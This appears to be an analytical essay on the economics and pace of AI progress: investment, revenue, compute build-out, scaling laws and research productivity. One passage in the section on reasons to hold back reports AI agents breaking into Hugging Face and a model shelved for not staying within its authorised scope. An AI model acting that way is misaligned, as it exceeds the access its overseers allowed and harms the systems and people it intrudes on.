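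Human-level AI would have been as valuable in 1970 as it would be now, but even investors who anticipated that value would have had reason to spend very little on it then, because the payoff was distant. Suppose an investor in 1970 was sure that human-level AI would be worth $1 trillion in fifty years, and wanted a return of 10 per cent a year. That trillion would have been worth about $8.5 billion in 1970. If the investor gave a particular project a 1 per cent chance of getting there first and expected to keep a tenth of the value, the project was worth $8.5 million, which is less than the price of one supercomputer. Investors will fund a weak system for its eventual payoff only if they believe that the payoff is fairly near and that the present approach leads to it.

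Governments also provided much of the early money, and they had reasons other than profit to give it or take it away. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council in 1973 that AI had not delivered the impact its researchers had promised, and support for the field shrank. Bostrom allowed for reluctant funders in his forecast. He thought that after the best supercomputers became as powerful as the brain, AI researchers might have to wait up to ten years to get a computer that powerful, or less if funding agencies came to appreciate what AI could do.

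Income did not guarantee progress either. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. Russell and Norvig (2020), in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, describe one that checked orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. They say the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Then the market collapsed, and many AI companies failed because they could not deliver what they had promised. Expert systems were hard to build and maintain for complicated subjects. They handled uncertainty poorly and couldn't learn from experience, so specialists had to write and repair the rules by hand.

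Investors in expert systems had seen the approach work and customers pay for it, which is more evidence than the argument about weak AI requires. But they hadn't seen how quickly the systems would become harder to improve. The comparison is imperfect because each expert system did one narrow job, so success in checking computer orders was poor evidence about other tasks. A general system at least shows that its method works on many kinds of task, though not that the system will keep improving at all of them.

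### Revenue, returns and prices

The recent history of language models fits the anticipation argument better, although investors also partly waited for a demonstration. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, ten times the sum in Yudkowsky's imagined board meeting. This was almost a year before GPT-3, when OpenAI had negligible sales and its best language model was the much weaker GPT-2. Investment also jumped after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT was a fairly small technical step beyond OpenAI's existing models, but ordinary people could use it easily, and millions did. Within two months Microsoft had announced a further investment, which press reports put at $10 billion.

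Large revenues came later. OpenAI's annualised revenue, roughly its latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News (*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). Axios reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). Reuters had reported a similar figure for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in August 2026 (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Both 2026 figures come from unnamed sources, but the growth would be extraordinary even if the true numbers were half as large.

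Investors are still paying mostly for expected future revenue. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. That valuation is about twenty times the company's reported annual revenue. Large technology companies are also spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Even so, Anthropic underestimated demand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned its capacity for tenfold annual growth, but revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, as Clubic (May 2026) reported in *It surprised us*. If a developer can underestimate demand by this much, some of the added resources have to come after the payoff instead of before it.

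Customers' returns are less impressive. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) reports that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

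These results look like the twenty-step job, where AI makes one step much faster but the remaining steps delay the finished product. If so, many firms are still on the flat part of the curve and, like the investors, are paying because they expect to get past it. The income AI developers get from these firms is less secure than it looks, as the sellers of expert systems discovered. But a technology that already brings in tens of billions of dollars while most customers see no effect on profit could earn much more if better systems removed the remaining obstacles.

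The price of any given level of ability has fallen fast. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the cheapest model to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Prices on the ARC-AGI puzzles fell even faster. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, estimated that an early version of OpenAI's o3 model needed about $4,500 of computing per puzzle in December 2024 to score 88 per cent on the test's first version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* reports that by early 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at 52 cents a puzzle.

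Falling prices affect the investor's calculation in two ways. They enlarge the market by making AI worthwhile for jobs that could never have justified $4,500. They also shorten the time a developer can charge a high price for a model, because rivals soon offer something as good for far less. As long as customers will pay extra for the newest model, this quick copying gives developers a reason to keep improving their systems, and the weaker the current system is, the sooner its income disappears.

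### Reasons to hold back

A developer may have a better system and decide not to sell it. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2, a weak system, because it feared that people would use it to produce misleading text (*Better Language Models and Their Implications*, 2019). OpenAI released the model nine months later, but the delay didn't stop the company from working on its next model, GPT-3, which it introduced in 2020.

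Developers of strong systems have had weightier reasons to hold back. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models that August. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) says the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Of these two measures, only the training pause slows improvement directly. The danger that led to the pause comes from capable systems, so it gives developers little reason not to improve a weak one.

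Competition weakens even these restraints. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Gan (2026) built an economic model of this pressure in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers a later stage than weak AI, from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. Each lab gains a commercial prize by arriving early but bears only part of the catastrophic risk that its speed creates. In Gan's example, three racing labs cross this stage in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interest. If only one lab slows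 down, its rivals slow down only part of the way. The White House accord on AI that six companies signed in September 2026 does not change the speed in Gan's model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit the pace of development.

These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the level of danger from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that racing labs would put half their compute into research. His model therefore calculates how strong competition would have to be to produce such a race, but can't show that it is that strong. In the model, if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Real rivals copy each other only after a delay, so a developer can still gain a lead worth racing for.

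Waiting also delays better services for customers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) estimated the resulting loss for a lab that first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path. Because the lab's compute keeps growing, it can later follow that path with a smaller share of its machines. In the version with the smallest loss, the lab spends seven and a half months on safety and customers lose about 4 per cent of the value of five years of service. The AI Futures Project estimates that the closest rival country would need about a year to catch up if the leading one halted its frontier development, so a pause of that length could eliminate the leader's whole advantage.

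## How fast computing power can be added, and what it buys

A developer who decides to spend more on a weak system still has to obtain working chips. How long this takes depends mainly on how many chips the developer wants.

### From a decision to working chips

A company can add computing power to a project fastest by moving chips it already owns from other projects, which takes days. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a leading lab at full speed puts half its compute into making its models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. That lab could not double its research compute even if it stopped serving customers. But a weak system may be only a side project. If it uses 1 per cent of a company's chips, giving it 20 per cent would multiply its compute by twenty.

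A developer who needs more computing power has to rent, buy or build it. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates how long each step takes. The costs below are for a lab's whole stock of compute, which is far more expensive than a single training run.

| Step | Size of investment | Typical delay |
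|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Building a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | about $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

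Some developers have beaten these delays. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, built its first Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Larger sites take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes. Epoch AI normally assumes that a building starts providing compute 150 days after its roof is complete, because workers must first fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network.

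Epoch AI concluded from these delays that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and that amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have reached a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI thought the longer waits would delay this until about 2035. Part of its reasoning was that investors would rather fund one tenfold increase and see what it earns than fund a thousandfold increase at once. If each increase takes longer to build, they also wait longer to find out whether it paid off.

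These waits hardly matter for a weak system running on rented chips, at the top of the table, but they matter a great deal to a developer already near the bottom.

### What the largest companies are adding

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Most of this goes on data centres and chips, although Amazon's total also includes warehouses. Bank of America thinks the big data-centre companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

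The companies can no longer pay for all this from their own income. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. Lenders have kept funding them so far. A case study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

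Supply is a more pressing problem. Microsoft, which has more money than almost any other company, cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside firms were late in delivering capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said that demand still exceeded supply. This roughly matches Bostrom's 1998 prediction that massive extra funding would add little computing power in the short term.

The largest sites have still grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. A gigawatt of such capacity costs about $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing equipment.

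According to Epoch AI, the record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Computing capacity has grown faster because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs around 10^15 simple operations a second. The largest site had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the equivalent of 1.4 million. These records do not yet show the slowdown that Epoch AI predicted.

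Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their newest models, but the size of their data centres gives an idea of what is possible. With its expected 1.4 million H100 equivalents running at 30 per cent of peak speed for two months, Colossus 2 would perform about 2 × 10^27 operations, about 7,000 times the 3 × 10^23 or so used to train GPT-3. In its study of delays, Epoch AI thought leading labs might increase training compute fivefold a year for another year or two, partly by using a larger share of their chips for training.

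Electricity limits how fast companies can add computing power. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that many developers therefore use natural gas turbines, which are relatively cheap, run all day and take less time to build. Construction workers are also scarce. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* observes that the Abilene site employs more than 5,000 workers for 1.2 gigawatts. At that rate, 100 gigawatts would take about 417,000 workers, and the United States has only 800,000 electricians. The piece nonetheless warns against underestimating how much equipment suppliers can expand when buyers pay enough.

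Memory has also run short. AI chips need fast memory next to the processor to hold a model's numbers while the model runs. In October 2025 the South Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said it had sold all the memory chips it would make in 2026. That December its American rival Micron said in *Micron Announces Exit from Crucial Consumer Business* that it would stop selling memory to consumers to better supply its larger customers. Making more memory requires more factory space, which takes years to add.

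Because of these shortages, a small developer with a promising weak system has to outbid companies that want all the chips they can get, though the world has far more chips to rent than it did in 2020.

### How much room a system has left

Bostrom thought that unused compute might make improvement easy. The amount left for a system depends on how much its developers have already applied.

Suppose a training run uses a tenth of its chips' working life. A run that costs $1 million then needs $10 million worth of chips, which a developer can rent. The table gives the value of the chips needed for larger runs, ignoring changes in chip prices.

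| Size of new run | System first trained for $1 million | System first trained for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | $100 million | $100 billion |
| 100 times larger | $1 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1,000 times larger | $10 billion | $10 trillion |

The developer of the cheap system can increase its computing power a hundredfold in about half a year by buying chips. A further tenfold increase needs a very large data centre, which takes two or three years to build unless the developer can rent one. The final run costs $1 billion, a thousand times as much as the first.

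A developer who has already spent $1 billion on training can't do the same. The first tenfold step would take $100 billion worth of chips, more than twice what a one-gigawatt site costs. The thousandfold step would cost more than the $7 trillion that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise for chips and data centres in 2024, a sum that investors and chip manufacturers found hard to believe. So if two systems make the same mistakes on the same tasks, one might still improve greatly within a year while the other barely improves.

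GPT-3 was cheap, probably costing a few million dollars to train. Developers had room to spend more on training, and they have been using up that room ever since.

Grace objected in 2014 that a system would have few unused resources by the time it was any good. If a machine can learn from reading, she argued, its developers will have given it most of the internet to read while getting it to that level. If extra hardware is cheap and helps, they will already be using a lot of it. AI Impacts makes the same point, and adds that a sudden jump would happen only if the opportunity to use more hardware appeared suddenly, which it sees no particular reason to expect.

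This is convincing for resources that cost little. It is less convincing for the developer in the first column of the table, who isn't spending the other $999 million because they don't have it. The resource response would provide that money. Grace's objection is therefore strong for a weak system that is well funded, but much less so for one that is poorly funded.

Unused compute can also build up while developers are held back, as it did during the decline in funding that Moravec described. Gan models the same effect in a pause agreed between two rival countries. In his example, installed compute keeps doubling every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to reach the level where its rival stopped, but two years in, it would need less than six.

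Some people conclude that developers should keep building ever larger systems so that unused hardware doesn't accumulate. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that using hardware as it arrives would not guarantee gradual change, because intelligence may have thresholds. It gives the example of human intelligence, which developed gradually from that of our ape-like ancestors but had very different results.

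### Byrnes's case for a cheap new kind of AI

Grace's objection assumes that developers improve one line of systems step by step. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the important system will come from a different line. He doesn't think large language models will ever be able to found and run a company without human help. He expects someone to find a learning method closer to the brain's, and thinks it would need very little of what language models need so much of:

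- **Compute.** He guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could train a system to human level and run it at human speed.
- **Research.** He guesses that 0 to 30 person-years of work would take it from its first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research over the same stretch.
- **Time.** He expects this stretch to last two years at most, and possibly no time at all if one training run covers the whole of it.

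His main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and the outer layer, which he believes does most of the learning, repeats roughly the same structure about a hundred million times. Humans invented farming and rockets with this one design, although it could not have evolved specifically for either.

Byrnes also explains why there would be so little weak AI along the way. A language model learns by imitating human text, so it picks up many abilities early and then, in his view, has trouble getting beyond what people have written. A brain-like system would have to work everything out from scratch, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess from its own games. Its developers would do most of their work before it could do anything language models can't, so little would be left to fix after that.

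Christiano's general argument is that someone would already have found and used anything so valuable. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare, but points to simple ideas that people missed for a long time, such as wheels on suitcases. Mathematicians have also not managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though a proof would bring a $1 million prize and lasting fame.

He also answers those who expect developers to use extra speed, size and copies early to make up for a poor design. For progress to be slow, he says, the system must have a defect that allows impressive results yet remains after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

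If he is right about compute, the unused resources would be enormous. Customers had received the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. The developers could run the new system on any of these they could rent.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this argument. The brain shows that a better learning method is possible, but not that researchers can find it easily, and decades of work have produced no agreed theory of how the brain's outer layer learns. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses, and the fact that he can't think of an obstacle is weak evidence about a machine nobody has built. In reply to similar arguments, AI Impacts says that society has made many simple inventions before, but few caused a sudden jump.

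His view also gives little support to the argument that investment would turn a weak AI into a capable one. He expects the new system to improve quickly "even without any particular increase in optimization power", so it would not need a surge of investment. He thinks language models, which did go through a long weak stage, are the kind of AI that takes huge effort to improve.

### What ten times the compute does to prediction error

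For language models, researchers have measured what extra compute buys. A model in training repeatedly predicts the next token of a text, and its error is low when it gives the correct token a high probability. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula for this error to more than 400 models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). People call it the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model they trained to test their results:

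L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the model's average error on each token. The error on one token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
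- A and α (alpha) determine how much error comes from the model's limited size, and how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β (beta) do the same for limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fit was faulty because the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied that a model like Chinchilla should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, which their other two methods supported. The corrected values, E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, also give about 20.

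Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model (N) and more data (D). The best split is the point where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the error. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds this point by setting the slope of the error to zero, and shows that the best N grows in proportion to compute raised to the power β / (α + β). With the corrected values this power is 0.51, so ten times the compute should go into a model about 3.3 times larger and about 3.1 times as much data.

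If the developer divides the compute this way, the part of the error above E shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −αβ / (α + β), which is −0.178. Since 10^−0.178 is 0.66, ten times the compute removes about 34 per cent of the error that compute can remove. For Chinchilla the formula gives these figures:

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 228 billion |
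| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| Error that more compute could remove | 0.157 | 0.104 |
| Error that would remain (E) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Total error | 1.974 | 1.921 |

The total falls by less than 3 per cent. Halving the removable part takes about 49 times the compute. A thousandfold increase, such as from $1 million to $1 billion, cuts that part by 71 per cent. Going on to $10 billion would remove a third of what is left, but that third is only a tenth of the original removable part.

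### Why lower error is not the same as skill

When error falls from 1.974 to 1.921, the typical probability the model gives to the correct token rises only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. These small gains multiply over a passage, so the larger model would give a real paragraph of 100 tokens about 200 times the probability that the smaller one would.

A small drop in a model's error can accompany a large gain in its test scores, as Chinchilla shows. Hoffmann and colleagues trained it with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. The corrected formula predicts that its error would be less than 1 per cent below Gopher's. But it scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to physics, which was over 7 points more than Gopher.

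By the same formula, Gopher's developers would have needed almost twice the compute to match Chinchilla's error without changing how they divided it between model size and training data. Well-funded developers had therefore overlooked a nearly free improvement, which is some evidence against Grace. But that improvement was equivalent to only about a doubling of compute, while a surge of money could multiply a cheap system's compute by a hundred.

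Error only loosely predicts skill because it is averaged over every token, and most tokens are easy or don't matter much. In a legal opinion, predicting the style slightly better might lower the average error as much as getting the crucial "not" right, but only the second improvement would help a client. Many tasks also have thresholds, like the insurance job with twenty steps.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses several cases where skill does not improve steadily with scale. Some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. In "inverse scaling", larger models do worse at a task. In "grokking", a model suddenly starts getting new examples right long after it has memorised its training examples. The scaling law predicts none of this, so a developer can forecast the error of a model ten times larger quite well without knowing which jobs it will be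 able to do.

The constants in the formula also hold only for a particular network design and kind of data. Byrnes notes that researchers already found different curves for two designs in 2020, so a new kind of AI might follow a very different curve.

### Spending compute when the model is used

Besides training, developers can use compute to let a finished model do more work on each question. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or make many attempts and choose among them. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. A developer who can check answers automatically, as with much computer code, can keep one that works. Without a check, the developer might take the most common answer, which helps only if the model gives the correct answer more often than any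 particular wrong one.

OpenAI (2024), in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, tested its o1 model on an American school mathematics competition. The model got 74 per cent of the problems right with one attempt at each, 83 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a second program ranked 1,000 attempts.

Published results do not fit the claim in El Louadi's *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that such gains level off after two to four extra steps of reasoning. The early version of o3 scored 76 per cent on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute. Halving the errors is a small improvement for that much extra compute, but the gains had clearly not stopped after a few steps.

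Letting a model work longer on each question is a quick way to use more compute, because the developer doesn't have to train a new model and can use chips it already has. But it makes every question more expensive. Suppose a tenfold larger training run would cost an extra $900 million, while letting the present model work ten times longer would raise the cost of a question from 1 cent to 10. The two options would cost the same at 10 billion questions, assuming the larger model also costs 1 cent per question. Longer work is therefore cheaper for a few hard problems, but not for a popular service. For the same reason, companies often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which wastes training compute but makes the model cheaper to run.

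Extra attempts and longer reasoning help the weakest systems least. A model with no chance of solving a problem will still fail after a thousand attempts, and if a system can't follow an argument for three steps, letting it take thirty steps won't help.

### Do smaller gains on MMLU mean diminishing returns?

El Louadi also argues that AI research is seeing diminishing returns. He writes that annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

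The fall in points gained proves little, because no model can score more than 100 per cent. The 2021 gain of 16.1 points matches the step from GPT-3 (43.9 per cent) to Gopher (60 per cent). In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* reported a score of 86.4 per cent for its new model. After that, no later model could improve on the score by another 16.1 points.

A fairer measure is the share of mistakes that each step removed. Gopher made 29 per cent fewer mistakes than GPT-3, and a model that improved by 3.6 points from 88 per cent would make 30 per cent fewer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) estimated that 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so the real ceiling is probably below 100 per cent, which would make the later gain look better still. In log odds, which Koedinger and colleagues used for students, the later gain is smaller, at 0.40 against Gopher's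 0.65. So progress on the test slowed somewhat or not at all, depending on the measure, and neither measure shows a slowdown as large as the fall from 16.1 to 3.6 points.

El Louadi could still be right about the falling return on money. If spending rose almost fivefold while each year removed the same share of mistakes, a dollar bought much less by the end. His spending figures are shaky because they combine estimates from several firms and end with a projection. But the scaling law supports the same conclusion without them, since cutting the removable error by another third takes ten times the compute.

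Returns of this kind allow steady progress as long as developers can keep multiplying their compute. If the four largest spenders kept raising their investment by 84 per cent a year, in just under four years they would be investing more than $7 trillion a year, ten times the present level.

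## How fast developers can find better methods

A developer can also improve a system by finding methods that get more out of each chip. People have to find those methods, and they learn at human speed. So even if a machine can get through twenty years of experience in two years, the next version may be delayed while developers work out how to build it.

### Why research is hard to hurry

Researchers take a long time to train, and the training has been getting longer. The economist Benjamin Jones argues that this is because each generation has to learn more of what earlier ones discovered before it can add anything. His *Age and Great Invention* (2010) found that Nobel prizewinners and great inventors began producing major ideas about eight years later in life at the end of the twentieth century than at its beginning. People can shorten their training by specialising, but then they need more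 colleagues. Jones's *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) found that the average number of inventors on an American patent rose from about 1.7 in 1975 to about 2.3 by the end of the 1990s.

A developer can avoid the wait by hiring people who are already trained. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff at leading AI labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Universities can't produce experienced researchers that fast, so the labs must have hired many of them from other employers and fields. The team working on a weak system could grow from ten people to a hundred within months, but a lab that already employs thousands of specialists has far fewer left to hire.

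Hiring more researchers also doesn't make up for a lack of talent. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Standard economic models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

Members of larger teams also spend more time keeping each other informed. Among ten people, 45 pairs might need to talk, and among a hundred people, 4,950 might. Frederick Brooks, who had managed a huge software project at IBM, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding programmers to a late project makes it later, partly because experienced staff have to stop and teach the new ones. If several teams look for the same improvement, all but one of them may be wasting their time.

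Experiments cause a further delay, because researchers often need one result before they can design the next test. If a test takes two weeks and planning the next one takes another, a team gets through about 17 rounds a year. A hundred teams could try a hundred ideas in each round, but they would still get through only 17 rounds. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that training a new generation of models can take months, and that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once. It also says that better methods ease both problems by reducing the compute and time that experiments need. If a discovery halves the compute needed for training, the two-week test takes one week.

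Experiments use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on the final training of released models, with the rest going on experiments and other training. Doubling the staff may therefore achieve little if the new researchers have no chips for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, but their results were inconclusive.

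### A formula for the pace of research

Economists describe these limits with a research production function, which relates what goes into research to how fast technology improves. In Tadepalli's version it is:

improvement per year = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI methods it can stand for efficiency, so that if A doubles, developers need half as much compute for the same performance.
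- R is the research input, such as the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the penalty on parallel effort. At 1 there is no penalty, and the lower it is, the more extra effort goes to waste.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0 they don't get harder, and a fixed team improves A by the same percentage every year.
- δ (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed.

If λ is one half, the pace of improvement grows with the square root of research input, so doubling the pace takes four times the input and going ten times as fast takes a hundred times. In the earlier invented example, a system took ten years to climb from 40 to 90 points, and a tenfold surge in input cut that to one year. With λ at one half, the same surge makes developers only 3.2 times as fast, so the climb takes a little over three years even if improvement gets no harder along the way.

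The second table adds the assumption that ideas get harder to find. Here λ is one half and β is 1, and a team of 100 doubles efficiency in its first year.

| | 100 researchers | 400 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of efficiency | 1 year | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 2 years | 1 year |
| Third doubling | 4 years | 2 years |

The larger team is always twice as fast, but both teams slow down. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the developer would have to quadruple its staff every year.

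Other industries have had to add researchers in much the same way. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at a roughly steady rate for decades because companies kept hiring. This supports the premise that more resources produce more progress, but most of the extra researchers only kept the pace from falling. The paper also found that research productivity across the American economy halved about every 13 years.

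When progress is steady, the ratio of λ to β equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input, so researchers can estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI methods become three times as efficient each year and that research input also triples, which gives a ratio of 1. If research input stopped growing and λ and β were both one half, efficiency would rise sevenfold over three years instead of 27-fold. So much of today's progress already comes from growth in research input.

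The ratio of λ to β doesn't determine how much a sudden surge in research input would help. A tenfold increase initially makes progress ten times as fast if λ and β are both 1, but only 1.8 times as fast if both are a quarter. Steady past growth fits both cases equally well, so people who quote a λ of one half are assuming it.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute a newer method needs to match an older result. For example, the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The table gives other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli and Forethought collected or made.

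| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Training language models, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold |
| Training language models at small scale | 1.5-fold |
| Training language models at the largest scale | 2.5-fold |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold |
| Training language models, from a survey of 231 models | about 3-fold |
| Running open models on graduate-level science questions | 3.2-fold |
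| Training and running language models, a compromise between two estimates | 4-fold |
| All improvements to language models, higher estimate | 10-fold |

The differences matter a great deal to a developer who can't get more chips. If methods improve tenfold a year, one year of improvement is equivalent to having ten times the compute. The same gain takes about two years at threefold a year, and more than 25 years at 1.09-fold.

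Some of the disagreement is about what to count. The threefold estimate, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024), covers only the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers also improve models afterwards, for example by training them to follow instructions or giving them tools. Forethought reports that a single such improvement often raises performance in its area as much as using five times the training compute would. New abilities are also hard to express as savings in compute. ChatGPT was much better at conversation than the model it came from, but nobody knows how much extra compute that model would have needed to match it.

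The data are also poor. Researchers can't usually observe the quality of a developer's methods, so they take the total improvement, subtract what extra compute should have achieved, and credit the rest to better methods. That remainder also includes better training data, which some researchers think accounts for most of the progress. Any error in the compute estimate also causes an error in the estimate for methods, and since 2024 there has been little public information about how much compute developers use for training. Ho and colleagues' range was already wide, from about 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year.

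The lowest figure has a different explanation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older designs with and without particular inventions and extrapolated the results to the largest models. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more as compute grows contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6.

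Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this dependence with an extreme case, in which capability equals compute multiplied by either compute or the quality of the methods, whichever is smaller. If both start at 10, capability is 100. If the methods become a hundred times better but compute doesn't change, capability stays at 100. If compute then rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. Real methods aren't this dependent on scale, but a developer short of chips will gain less from new methods than the usual estimates suggest.

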